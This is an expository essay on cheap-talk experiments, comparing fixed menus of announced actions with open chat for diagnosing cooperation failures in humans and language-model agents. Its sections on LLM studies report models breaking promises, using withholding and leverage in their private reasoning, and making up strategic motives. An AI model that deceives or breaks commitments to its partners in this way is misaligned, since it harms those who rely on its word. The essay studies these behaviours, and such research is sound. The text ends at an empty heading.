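# Menus of announced actions versus open chat for finding out why agents fail to cooperate

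## Failed cooperation and two ways of letting agents talk first

A cooperation failure is an outcome that leaves everyone involved worse off than they could have been by acting together. Game theorists model such failures as small games in which each player's numerical payoff depends on what everyone chooses. Experimenters have people play these games for money to find out why the failures happen. A standard method is to let the players exchange messages first and see whether play changes. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on agents built from large language models. In both cases, the experimenter has to decide whether players pick from a short list of announcements or write whatever they like, and the decision affects how much anyone learns about the original failure.

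### One outcome, several causes

In the stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each earns 4. If only one hunts the stag, that agent earns 0 and the other earns 3 from the hare. If both hunt hares, each earns 2. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a stag hunt with these payoffs.

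If both agents hunt hares, they earn 2 each when they could have earned 4 each, and an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell why. A prisoner's dilemma can end the same way, with both agents protecting themselves and earning less than if both had cooperated. The table shows what an agent earns in each game, depending on what its partner does.

| Game | Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
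|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag (cooperate) | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The difference between the games appears when we include *p*, the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will cooperate. In the stag hunt, stag earns 4*p* on average and hare earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or not expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so it sensibly chooses hare, although it would much prefer a successful stag hunt.

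In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, so it is better for every value of *p*. Confidence that the partner will cooperate increases this advantage, from 1 point against a certain defector to 2 points against a certain cooperator.

Miscoordination is failure among agents who would all cooperate if each were confident that the others would. Two hare hunters who both put *p* below 2/3 fit this definition exactly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left), and put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies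 without the extra training. Both models had the same aim. It is less clear whether either could have switched sides if it had known the other's rule. If not, the case is closer to incompetence.

Deliberate conflict occurs when cooperation fails because at least one agent prefers not to cooperate even when it expects the others to. Any agent that cares only about its own score will have this preference in the prisoner's dilemma, but deliberate conflict can also occur in the stag hunt. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead of its partner, not how many points it has, will always hunt hares, because doing so puts it 3 points ahead of a stag hunter and never leaves it behind.

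The reverse also happens. Farrell and Rabin (1996) remark in a footnote to *Cheap Talk*, their survey of the theory, that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a coordination game, because each wants to cooperate if the other does. For example, if an agent values joint cooperation at 5.5 points instead of the 3 in the table, it gains by cooperating whenever *p* exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the printed payoffs alone which kind of failure has occurred.

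Confusion is failure to cooperate because an agent misunderstands the game or cannot work out its best action. For example, a hunter might mistake the 4 for a total that the two hunters will share. It then expects 2 from a joint stag hunt and 3 from the hare if its partner goes after the stag, so hare looks at least as good whatever the partner does. Experimental economists first worried that confusion might cause cooperation rather than prevent it. In public-goods games, each player can pay into a common fund or keep the money and still benefit from what others pay, and people contribute more than self-interest predicts. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, describe two rival explanations, that subjects are "confused", meaning that they make errors or do not understand the incentives, or that they have social motives such as altruism. Andreoni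 (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, attributed about half of all cooperation in his experiment to people who understood free-riding and chose to be kind anyway. Confusion may explain much of the rest, and experimenters have no reason to expect that it only increases cooperation.

These definitions sort failures by what an agent would do if it understood the game and were sure of its partner. Hammond and colleagues sort them differently. They use "miscoordination" mainly for agents with the same goals, and "conflict" for any outcome in which agents whose interests partly differ miss a joint gain. Taken strictly, this would make two agents who both hunt hare out of fear a case of conflict, since each would like the other to hunt the stag, whichever animal it hunts itself. Hammond and colleagues treat failures caused by incompetence separately, much as these definitions do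 with confusion.

The difference between unwilling and confused agents already matters in practice for language models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could have helped one another without losing anything but often did not. The researchers examined 8,807 "private thoughts", the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, from 45 runs. In OpenAI's o3, 39.3% of these contained explicit talk of withholding things or using them as leverage. In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, none did. The researchers conclude that the models that cooperated badly had mostly done so by choice, though they acknowledge that the reasons a model writes may justify a choice without having caused it.

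### Cheap talk as a test

Cheap talk consists of messages that agents send before acting, which Farrell and Rabin describe as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". For example, a hunter that announces that it will hunt stag loses nothing by saying so, remains free to hunt hares, and cannot prove its intention to its partner.

These limits make cheap talk useful for diagnosis. An experimenter could get more cooperation by fining every agent that hunts hares, but the fine would change the payoffs, so the agents would no longer be playing the game in which they failed. Cheap talk leaves the payoffs unchanged. If play changes after the messages, the messages must have changed what the agents believe (about the partner or about the game) or what they want.

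Suppose a hunter starts with *p* at 0.5 and its partner's announcement raises this to 0.8. Stag now earns 3.2 on average and hare 2.8, so the hunter switches. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes talk in stag hunts as reassurance, because it reduces the players' uncertainty about each other's decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change in belief raises the advantage of defecting from 1.5 points to 1.8. Farrell and Rabin analyze a dilemma with slightly different numbers and conclude that talking clearly cannot get the players to cooperate. The hunter who thinks the 4 is a shared total will also still prefer hare after hearing "stag", because the announcement doesn't correct its mistake. These examples assume that the listener believes the announcement. That is open to doubt even in the stag hunt, because a hare hunter earns 3 instead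 of 2 if it can persuade its partner to hunt stag.

The test also depends on the talk itself not changing the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin point out that a real prisoner might threaten to kill a partner who confesses. If the partner believes the threat, confessing becomes riskier and the payoffs are no longer those in the table. Laboratory experiments are designed to prevent this. Crawford describes the usual arrangement, in which experimenters pair players at random and anonymously, make it unlikely that the same two will meet again, and pay each player according to score.

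Language models aren't paid for their choices, so the experimenter writes the aim into their instructions. For example, the prompt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tells each agent that its sole objective is to maximise its own score. Buscemi and colleagues went further and assigned each agent a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality. A selfish agent in their experiments may therefore come close to deliberate conflict because of its instructions.

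A further difficulty is that the test assumes a message acts through its meaning, but any extra text in a language model's prompt may change its output. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, checked this with four small open-weight models playing four repeated games, including a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. They took decisions from recorded games and recomputed each one with the partner's real message, with unrelated filler text, and with no message. They measured how often a model could be expected to change its action from one round to the next. In Qwen 2.5, the real message cut this by 12.9 percentage points and the filler by 7.4. In Falcon 3, the filler cut it by 4.8 points, about as much as the real message, which cut it by 4.4.

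Switching between rounds is not the same as cooperating, and models of this size may be more easily disturbed than larger ones. But Buscemi and colleagues found an effect on cooperation itself. In their prisoner's dilemma with payoffs presented as penalties, two "cooperative" copies of Mistral Large cooperated at a rate of about 0.6 when the experimenters inserted meaningless random number sequences, compared with 0.85 or more under the other message conditions. Silence alone is therefore a poor baseline for language models. To attribute a change in play to beliefs or motives, an experimenter also needs a condition in which the agents receive text without content.

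### A menu entry, a promise and a conversation

The message format determines what the agents can say, and ranges from no messages, through a menu, to open chat. Crawford notes that experimenters have given players a common language either by restricting them to the labels of the game's actions or by letting them discuss the game in ordinary words. The examples below use invented messages to show how the main formats might look in the stag hunt.

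| Format | What the sender can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Choose from a fixed list of messages, each naming an action the sender says it will take | "I will hunt stag" (the alternative being "I will hunt hare") |
| Bare promise | Send one pre-written sentence that promises one action, or withhold it | "I promise to hunt stag" |
| Open chat | Write anything, at any length | "We get 4 each if we both hunt stag and only 2 each with hares. So let's both go for stag. I won't ditch you, I'd drop to 3 if I did." |

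The menu entry and the promise name the same action, but they differ in two ways. A promise commits the sender, so an agent that dislikes breaking its word may have a new motive to hunt the stag. Withholding the promise also communicates something, because the partner knows the agent could have made it.

The first sentence of the chat message gives a reason, which would also correct a partner who had misread the 4 as a shared total. The second proposes an action for the partner as well as the sender, which neither of the shorter formats allows. The last is meant to persuade the partner that the sender has nothing to gain by deserting. A longer conversation could add flattery, an appeal to fairness or an apology for the previous round.

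Experimenters have also restricted messages without using a menu, in which the experimenter decides beforehand what each message means and all the players know it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, four agents play a stag hunt that pays 10 to everyone if all four hunt the stag and 3 to anyone who hunts a hare. An agent does better with the stag only if it thinks the chance that all three others will join is above 3 in 10, which means trusting each of them at about 0.67 if their choices are independent. Each agent must first broadcast a single word of its own choosing. It may say "stag", which works like a menu entry, or "together", which names no action and which the others have to interpret. In one of Buscemi and colleagues' conditions, the agents could send only ten short numbers, to which the experimenters had given no meaning.

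### What an experimenter wants from a format

Crawford writes that a laboratory game must be designed so that researchers can interpret the results as responses to "a clearly identified game". A menu does well by this standard because it leaves fewer interpretations open. If two agents hunt hares in silence and stags after exchanging "I will hunt stag", the simplest account is that each had doubted the other. If they switch after the chat message in the table, they may have needed its explanation, its joint plan or its reassurance, and the change in play is the same in all three cases.

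The experimenter also wants the format to resemble how the agents really communicate, and language-model agents mostly use open language. Hammond and colleagues expect that, as language models improve, fewer failures will come from being unable to communicate, except when decisions take a split second or messages cost too much. If an agent fails to cooperate even when it can talk freely, a menu may not reproduce the problem. For example, the agent might talk its partner out of cooperating or obscure its intention with qualifications.

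Each thing that makes the talk more natural adds another possible explanation for the result, so the two aims conflict. Farrell and Rabin face this problem in theory. They analyse a job applicant, Sally, as if she could say only "My ability is high" or "My ability is low", and they call this simplification instructive but acknowledge that she could say other things.

Another of their examples shows how much the missing messages can matter. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but her prospective employer does not. If she can only name a task, and the employer believes her, she does best to name the right one, because she earns 2 from the right task and 1 from the wrong one. Suppose she can also say "I won't tell you". An employer who thinks the tasks equally likely to be the right one expects 1.5 from guessing, but gets 3 by hiring her as a manager who chooses the task herself.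 That job is also worth 3 to Sally, so she refuses to name the task. With only two messages, she seems forthcoming because she has no way to refuse.

A stag-hunt menu can mislead in the same way. An agent that means "I'll hunt stag if I'm sure of you" has to announce stag or hare, and either way the experimenter records a firmer intention than the agent had.

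## The case for menus of announced actions

A menu makes an agent name an action even when its real intention is "stag, if I'm sure of you", but the results are easy to count. Each trial yields one announcement and one action, so with two possible actions there are only four combinations. The table shows invented results for 100 agents that each send one announcement and then play the stag hunt described above.

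| | Hunted stag | Hunted hare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced stag | 62 | 23 | 85 |
| Announced hare | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The keep rate is the share of announcements that the sender then acts on. Here 62 agents announced stag and hunted it, and 12 announced hare and hunted it, so the keep rate is 74 out of 100, or 74%.

With a menu, nobody has to interpret text to tell what an agent announced. In open chat, someone has to decide whether "I'm leaning towards stag" counts as an announcement, and two readers might disagree. A menu also gives every agent the same opportunity to keep or break its word. In open chat, an agent that never commits to an action can't break a promise, so it may look more honest than an agent that speaks plainly.

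Publishing all four counts, rather than only the keep rate, lets readers see whether an announcement helps a listener predict what an agent will do. Across all 100 agents, 65% hunted stag. A listener who knew only this would expect 2.60 points from stag and 2.65 from hare, and would narrowly prefer hare. Of the 85 agents that announced stag, 73% hunted it. A listener who hears one of them announce stag expects 2.92 points from stag and 2.73 from hare, so it should hunt stag. If all 100 agents announced stag and 74 of them hunted it, the keep rate would again be 74%, but the announcement would no longer separate stag hunters from hare hunters, because every agent would make it.

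### What a broken announcement can mean

Twenty-three agents announced stag and hunted hare, and the payoffs determine how reasonable it is to call them liars. Suppose the partner in either game believes the announcement and cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sender earns 5 by breaking its word and 3 by keeping it, so self-interest is enough to explain 23 broken promises there. In the stag hunt, the sender earns 3 by breaking its word and 4 by keeping it. An agent that understands the game, cares only about its own score and expects its partner to hunt stag therefore has no reason to announce stag and then hunt hare.

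So each of the 23 must differ from that description in some way. Some may have doubted that their partners would believe them. An agent that expects to hunt stag alone does better to break its word, so this would be miscoordination that the announcement failed to prevent. Others may have wanted to finish ahead of their partners, which is deliberate conflict, or misread the payoffs, which is confusion. The count of 23 doesn't distinguish between these causes, or show whether an agent had already settled on hare when it announced stag. To learn when an agent decided, an experimenter needs something like a private plan, in which a language-model agent writes what it will announce and do, unseen by the others.

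If both players send announcements, the experimenter can narrow down why agents broke their promises by also recording what each agent heard, which expands the table from four cells to eight. If 18 of the 23 agents that announced stag and hunted hare had heard "hare" from their partners, they probably switched out of ordinary prudence, to avoid hunting stag alone. If 18 had heard "stag" instead, the remaining explanations for their switch are distrust, rivalry and confusion. The three agents that announced hare and hunted stag may likewise have switched because they heard "stag". An experimenter could attempt the same split with chat transcripts, but would first have to code both sides of every conversation.

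### When a listener should believe an announcement

Farrell tests an announcement by asking whether the sender would want to keep it if the listener believed it. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes "self-committing". "I will hunt stag" passes in the stag hunt, because the listener will hunt stag if they believe it, and the sender then does best by hunting stag too. "I will cooperate" fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because the sender earns more by defecting whatever the listener does.

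The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this test too weak. His *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) uses a stag hunt in which joint stag pays 9 each, joint hare pays 7 each, and a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter gets 8 while the stag hunter gets nothing. A player that plans to hunt hare still wants its partner to hunt stag, because it then earns 8 instead of 7, so it will announce stag just as an honest stag hunter would. In Aumann's view, an agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do". The announcement is not what Farrell and Rabin call "self-signaling", a term for messages that the sender wants the listener to believe if and only if they are true.

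The payoffs in the 100-agent example have the same structure, since a hare hunter earns 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if not. Of the 35 hare hunters in the table, 23 announced stag and 12 announced hare. If all 35 had announced stag, a listener who heard "stag" would know only that 65% of agents hunt stag, which it could have known before anyone spoke, and the listener would go back to hunting hare. How much Aumann's objection matters in practice therefore depends on how many hare hunters announce hare, and a menu lets an experimenter count them.

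The order of decisions may also matter. Farrell argued in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but that matters are "rather unclear" if the message comes first. A player that has already chosen hare only has to consider what it would like its partner to do, whereas a player that speaks first can still choose its move based on whether its partner believes "stag". If the partner does, the best response is to hunt stag.

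Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas on students in Barcelona. He told players that he would re-pair them at random in each of ten periods, and he kept their identities hidden. One player in each pair marked A or B on a form reading "I intend to play", which was delivered to the partner. Both then chose an action. In the stag hunts, two players who both hunted stag earned 90 each, and two who both hunted hare earned 70 each. If they chose differently, the hare hunter earned 80 and the stag hunter earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner would also hunt stag was above 67%, 86% or 88%, respectively.

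When Charness allowed no messages, players chose stag 35% of the time, and both members of a pair chose it in 16% of cases. With a message before the action, these figures rose to 91% and 86%. Once messages were available, the danger of hunting alone made almost no difference, and players chose stag 90%, 92% and 91% of the time in the three versions. The effect of the message was highly significant even in a test that treated each group of six players as a single observation.

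He also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same written form, and a stag hunt in which the sender recorded its action before filling in the message. Because the messages came from a menu, his published counts fit the format of the 100-agent table directly. The rows below cover only senders, and "stag" means cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Treatment | Announced stag, chose stag | Announced stag, chose hare | Announced hare, chose hare | Announced hare, chose stag | Keep rate |
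|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 296 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 93% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 84 | 63 | 32 | 1 | 64% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 7 | 64 | 17 | 2 | 27% |

The contrast between the stag hunt with the message first and the prisoner's dilemma is the best evidence here that a menu can help diagnose a failure. In both games, most senders promised to cooperate. They kept 94% of those promises in the stag hunt and 10% in the prisoner's dilemma, as Farrell's test predicts. The low rate in the prisoner's dilemma also rules out the explanation that people simply feel bound by what they have put in writing. In the stag hunt, one pre-written sentence raised the share of pairs who both chose stag from 16% to 86%, so most of the failures without messages were probably miscoordination.

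When senders chose their action before announcing it, the results were much closer to what Aumann expected. Senders still claimed stag in 147 of 180 cases, but only 84 of those claims were true. In some groups nearly every stag claim was true, and in others almost none were. On the strict test, Charness could not distinguish this treatment from silence, although less cautious tests suggested a small benefit. Although payoffs are the same in either order, an experimenter who lets agents choose an action before announcing it may get different results from one who has them announce first.

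Charness's counts also support Aumann's claim about motives. In the stag hunts with the message first, 19 of the 30 senders who hunted hare had announced stag. In a further set of sessions, he used payoffs from an earlier experiment in which hare paid the same whatever the partner did. Hare hunters there gained nothing by falsely announcing stag, and only 3 of 23 did so. In another set, hare hunters earned 900 if their partner hunted stag and 700 if not, and all 13 announced stag. These numbers are small, and the same people contributed several decisions each, but they suggest that hare hunters do pose as stag hunters when they gain from it. The message still worked because few senders chose hare when the message came first.

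One-way messages between two players are an easy case. Charness notes that an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages had much weaker results. Larger groups are harder still. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play eight rounds of games with actions numbered 1 to 7. In half or slightly more of their 28 sessions, every player first sent a number to indicate its planned action, then saw how many players had sent each number.

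In their minimum game, a player earned $0.60 plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone chose, minus $0.10 times its own number. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30. If all chose 1, each earned $0.70, and a player that chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. This is a stag hunt that fails if even one player hunts hare. In the median game, earnings depended on the group's middle choice, so one player who deviated did little harm to the others.

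By the last round, most players chose 7 in seven of the eight median-game sessions with messages, compared with two of eight without. In the minimum game, most players did so in six of eight sessions with messages and none of four without. Among players who announced 7 in the first round, 81% chose it in the median game and 86.2% in the minimum game. Aumann's objection implies that this rate should be lower in the minimum game. There, every player is at least as well off if the others choose higher numbers, so announcing 7 is attractive whatever a player plans to do. In the median game, a player who intends to choose 4 earns most if the median is 5, and so has no reason to announce 7. Blume and Ortmann conclude that in most cases self-commitment mattered more than the lack of self-signaling.

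Their data also show why the keep rate a player needs depends on group size. In a two-player stag hunt with the payoffs used here, a keep rate of 86% would reassure a partner, since 67% is enough. In a group of nine whose members all announce 7, a player needs all eight others to follow through. If each does so independently with a probability of 0.862, the chance of that is about 30%. Two of the minimum sessions with messages never reached 7. One fell to the worst outcome and the other settled around 4 and 5. Many players in these sessions announced 7 and chose a lower number, but some announced the safe number and then chose it. Blume and Ortmann tentatively attribute the latter to concern for the others.

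About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round of the minimum game, with or without messages. Messages helped only in later rounds. An experimenter who ran a single round of announcements might therefore have concluded that talk does not help.

### The same promises for every language model

Experimenters who study language models can control the announcement as well as the list it comes from. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, did this with nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in groups of three, four and five. They used six games. Three of these offer two actions:

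- Diners who will split the bill equally order a cheap or an expensive dish.
- Players decide whether to volunteer for a small cost that saves everyone else from a large loss.
- People choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go.

In the other three, each agent picks a number from 0 to 5:

- Fishermen decide how much to catch from a lake that collapses if the total is too high.
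- Players decide how many tokens to pay into a common fund.
- Workers choose how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort, as in Blume and Ortmann's minimum game.

Shi and colleagues queried one model at a time. They gave it the rules, told it to maximise its final payout, and listed what it had "publicly announced" and what the other agents had announced. They then asked for its actual choice and a brief reason. The researchers had written every announcement themselves, including the model's own, and they worked through all the distinct combinations. Five agents choosing from six numbers can produce 7,776 combinations, but only 252 are distinct because the players are interchangeable. The researchers asked for each decision five times and kept the most common answer.

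They counted a deviation whenever the model's action differed from its assigned announcement, and classified it by who would gain if all the others kept their word. For example, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The model is assigned an announcement of 2, and the others announce 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 10, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. If the model catches 1 instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1, so breaking the promise helps everyone. If it catches nothing, it earns nothing but still saves the lake for the others. The table shows the four categories and the average rate at which models made each type of deviation when the situation allowed one.

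| Deviation | Model's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

Under this sorting, the same combination of announcement and action can have different meanings in different games. Suppose two agents both announce cooperation and one breaks its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, so the deviation is selfish. In the stag hunt, it loses 1 point and its partner loses 4, so the deviation is sabotage. These labels describe consequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that motives may differ. In the volunteering game, an agent that breaks a promise to volunteer may be gambling that somebody else will step in. If no one else has announced that they will, their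 method labels the gamble as sabotage.

Overall, the models deviated in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

Much of the 56.6% follows from the decision to test every possible announcement, so it should not be read as the rate at which these models would break promises in ordinary use. The expensive dish always gives the diner a higher payoff, so an agent that ignores its announcement will order it every time and deviate whenever the researchers have assigned it "cheap", which is half the time. GPT-5 deviated in 50% of the diner scenarios. Contributing nothing to the common fund also gives the highest payoff in every case, and an agent that always does so departs from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5 deviated in 83% of those scenarios. Agents that wrote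 their own announcements would be unlikely to use all six numbers equally often. In these two games, GPT-5 behaved almost exactly as if it had no assigned promise.

A low deviation rate is no easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B kept its assigned promise in all the common-fund scenarios, where breaking it would have been selfish. But in the effort game it passed up more than 90% of the chances to earn more without making the group worse off. Shi and colleagues found such missed chances mostly in the games that need more calculation, and Qwen3-30B's five answers to the same question were the least consistent of any model's. It may have given more weight to keeping promises than the other models did, or it may have struggled to find the better action, and a menu records a kept promise in either case.

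### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues also asked whether models recognise that they are breaking a promise. They had another model, GPT-5.1, score the reasoning behind each of 20,428 deviations on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, and 2 means it mentions the announcement but not the departure from it. A score of 3 means it acknowledges a change in neutral terms, 4 means it uses words such as "lie" or "betray", and 5 means it treats the announcement strategically.

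The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking occurs without stated awareness and looks more like "unreflective payoff optimization" than deliberate deception. Across the whole sample, their counts support this only narrowly. The judge scored 10,132 deviations (49.6%) as 1 and another 885 as 2, together 54%. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, account for much of the total, with more than 80% of their deviations scored 1. Scores of 1 and 2 cover a majority of deviations in only four of the nine models, and only 21% in Qwen3-235B, so the abstract's claim that the pattern holds for most models is too strong.

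Another, simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "brief reasoning" and told the model to maximise its payout, so a model could answer fully without mentioning its announcement. The researchers note that their method can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and that some providers filter the reasoning they release. An agent that never mentions its announcement may have overlooked it or considered it irrelevant.

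### Why assign the promises, and what it costs

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements to separate the decision to break a promise from the decision to make it. They write that letting models write their own would conflate strategic communication with willingness to deviate. A model that announced only what it meant to do would face few temptations, while a model that made generous promises would face many, so their deviation rates would not be comparable. Assigning the announcements also lets an experimenter make sure that each one comes up often enough to study. In Charness's stag hunts with the message first, senders announced hare in only 15 of 330 pairings, which is too few to say much about how people treat that announcement.

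The drawback of assigning a promise is that the agent did not choose it. In the fishing game, the researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish. It caught 5 and wrote that it had announced 0 "to encourage others to catch more". It had not chosen the announcement, so it invented this motive. The judge gave this answer the top score for strategic awareness, although the strategy was the researchers'.

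Assigned announcements also cannot be used to test Aumann's objection, which is about whether an agent that plans to hunt hare will choose to say "stag". Here no agent chooses its message, so a listener could learn nothing about its plans from it. The design tests only how far a statement attributed to an agent constrains it when it is told to maximise its payout.

Shi and colleagues argue that if models deviate even from assigned commitments, they "would likely also deviate from self-generated ones". That is plausible for a model that ignores its announcement. It is less clear for a model that might treat its own earlier words as a reason to act. The inference also fails if a model left to itself would simply announce what it intended to do. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a companion study of repeated games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues did let the agents write their own announcements.

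## The case for open chat

A menu limits agents to naming an action, whether they write their own announcements or receive them from an experimenter. Naming an action can't convey some of the reasons agents fail to cooperate, such as a misread payoff or a grudge from the previous round. People usually deal with such problems by talking about them. The table lists five things they can do in open chat but not with a menu. Its messages are invented examples from two hunters who will play the stag hunt together every day for a week.

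| Use of language | Sample message | Cause of failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a joint plan | "You block the valley and I'll drive the stag towards you." | Miscoordination, because both are willing but have no shared plan |
| Explaining | "It's 4 each, not 4 between the two of us." | Confusion about the payoffs |
| Bargaining over contingencies | "I'm on hare today. If you go for stag anyway, I'll join you from tomorrow." | Miscoordination between agents who would each cooperate, but not first |
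| Threatening | "Desert me today and I'll hunt hares all week." | Deliberate conflict, or at least the speaker's suspicion of it |
| Reassuring | "Yesterday was a slip, I ticked the wrong box. I'm hunting stag today." | Miscoordination left over from an accident |

With a menu, the hunter who bargains would have to announce hare and the other four would all announce stag, so the experimenter would record the same announcement from four hunters who each had a different problem. The open messages give the experimenter clues about what to check next, though they don't prove what went wrong, since a hunter can invent an excuse. If hunters keep correcting each other about the payoffs, for example, the experimenter can rewrite the instructions and run the game again.

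The number of contingent plans quickly becomes too large for a menu. Suppose the hunters meet on two days, and each sees what the other did on the first day before choosing on the second. A complete plan names an action for the first day and a response to each of the partner's two possible choices, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. Over three days there are 128 plans, and over ten days the number of plans has 308 digits. In open chat, a hunter can pick out one of them by saying "I'll start with stag and then copy whatever you did the day before".

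### Experiments in which people needed words

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, compared restricted messages with chat in a public-goods game. Students at Brown University played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 10 experimental dollars and could put any whole number of them into a group account. Each dollar in the account paid 40 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor. A player therefore lost 60 cents by contributing a dollar, while the group as a whole gained 60 cents. Each player earned 10 dollars in a round if all four kept their money and 16 if all four contributed everything. For players who care only about their own earnings, this is a prisoner's dilemma with four people and eleven possible actions.

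In one treatment, players typed a "possible" contribution before every round and could revise it as they saw the others' numbers. They then made their real choices on a new screen. In another treatment, each group met in an anonymous online chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. They could write anything except threats, offers of side payments, obscenities and clues to their identity. A third set of groups talked face to face for five minutes before the first round.

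| Treatment | When players communicated | Average contribution (out of 10) | Contribution in round 10 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Never | 4.75 | 1.94 | 12.85 |
| Numerical messages | Before every round | 4.68 | 1.95 | 12.89 |
| Chat room | Before rounds 1, 4 and 7 | 8.14 | 5.21 | 14.88 |
| Face to face | Before round 1 | 9.62 | 7.81 | 15.77 |

The numerical messages had no effect on average, although players could exchange them more than three times as often as they could chat. Contributions were significantly higher with chat than with numerical messages, even with each group counted as a single observation (p = 0.004).

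Numerical messages had opposite effects in different groups, which the average does not show. In some groups, players used the numbers to reach high contributions. In others, players sent misleading numbers so they could keep their own money while the rest contributed, and these groups did worse than the least cooperative of the silent ones.

In the chat rooms, about a quarter of the messages about the game discussed the best strategy. One player wrote, "If we all keep putting in $10, we'll all earn $25." If everyone did this, each player would earn $25.80 (16 experimental dollars a round for ten rounds, at 13 real cents each, plus a $5 participation fee). In the numerical treatment, the same player could have typed only "10". Most of the other messages about the game were commitments to the common strategy or encouragement.

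Players also used the chat room to repair cooperation. Average contributions fell to 7.75 in round 3 and recovered to 9.42 after the chat before round 4. They fell to 6.92 in round 6 and recovered to 9.00 in round 7. One player dropped from 10 to 0 just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players cheated in those rounds because they knew they could soon regain the group's goodwill by talking, so the chance to apologise may have caused some of the lapses as well as helping to repair them.

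The design probably understates what a good menu can do. The instructions described the numerical entries as "possible" contributions, so a player could contribute a different amount without breaking a promise. A menu entry that read "I will contribute 10" might have worked better. The students also sat in the same room in every treatment, which may have made typed words more persuasive than they would be between distant strangers.

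In *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren (2007) had 264 University of Minnesota students play a trust game with partners in different buildings. The investor and the trustee each start with 10 experimental dollars. The investor can send any part of their 10 to the trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides what fraction of the tripled sum to return. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 20 of the resulting 30, both finish with 20. A trustee who cares only about money would instead return nothing and finish with 40. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, which leaves both with 10.

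Each student played ten times, with a new partner every time, usually five times under one of the conditions below and five under another:

- The partners exchanged no messages.
- The investor proposed an action for each of them by clicking on a table of payoffs, and the trustee clicked on the same pair of actions or a different one.
- The partners chatted by text for one minute and then made proposals by clicking in the same way.

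A proposal covers both players' actions, so it carries more information than a menu entry. The researchers added chat to the same clicks, so their comparison also isolates the effect of chat better than comparing typed numbers with a chat room.

Partners reached the outcome that gave each of them 20 in 33.0% of games without messages, 33.8% with proposals alone and 68.3% with chat. In the first five games, they agreed on a course of action 60% of the time with proposals alone and 79% with chat. Trustees in those early games returned a larger share with proposals alone than with no messages, but over all ten games the two conditions did not differ significantly.

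Two other experiments found the same ranking in different games. Cason and Mui (2015) studied collective resistance, where players must act together to resist successfully, and observed more coordination with rich communication than when players simultaneously signalled their intentions. Cooper and Kühn (2014) studied collusion in a two-stage game, where a player who is cheated in the first stage can retaliate in the second. Free-form chat produced the most cooperation, especially when it included threats, and a limited set of messages was a poor substitute. A menu of single actions cannot express a threat to retaliate, because the threat depends on what the other player does.

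### What a menu that changes nothing can show

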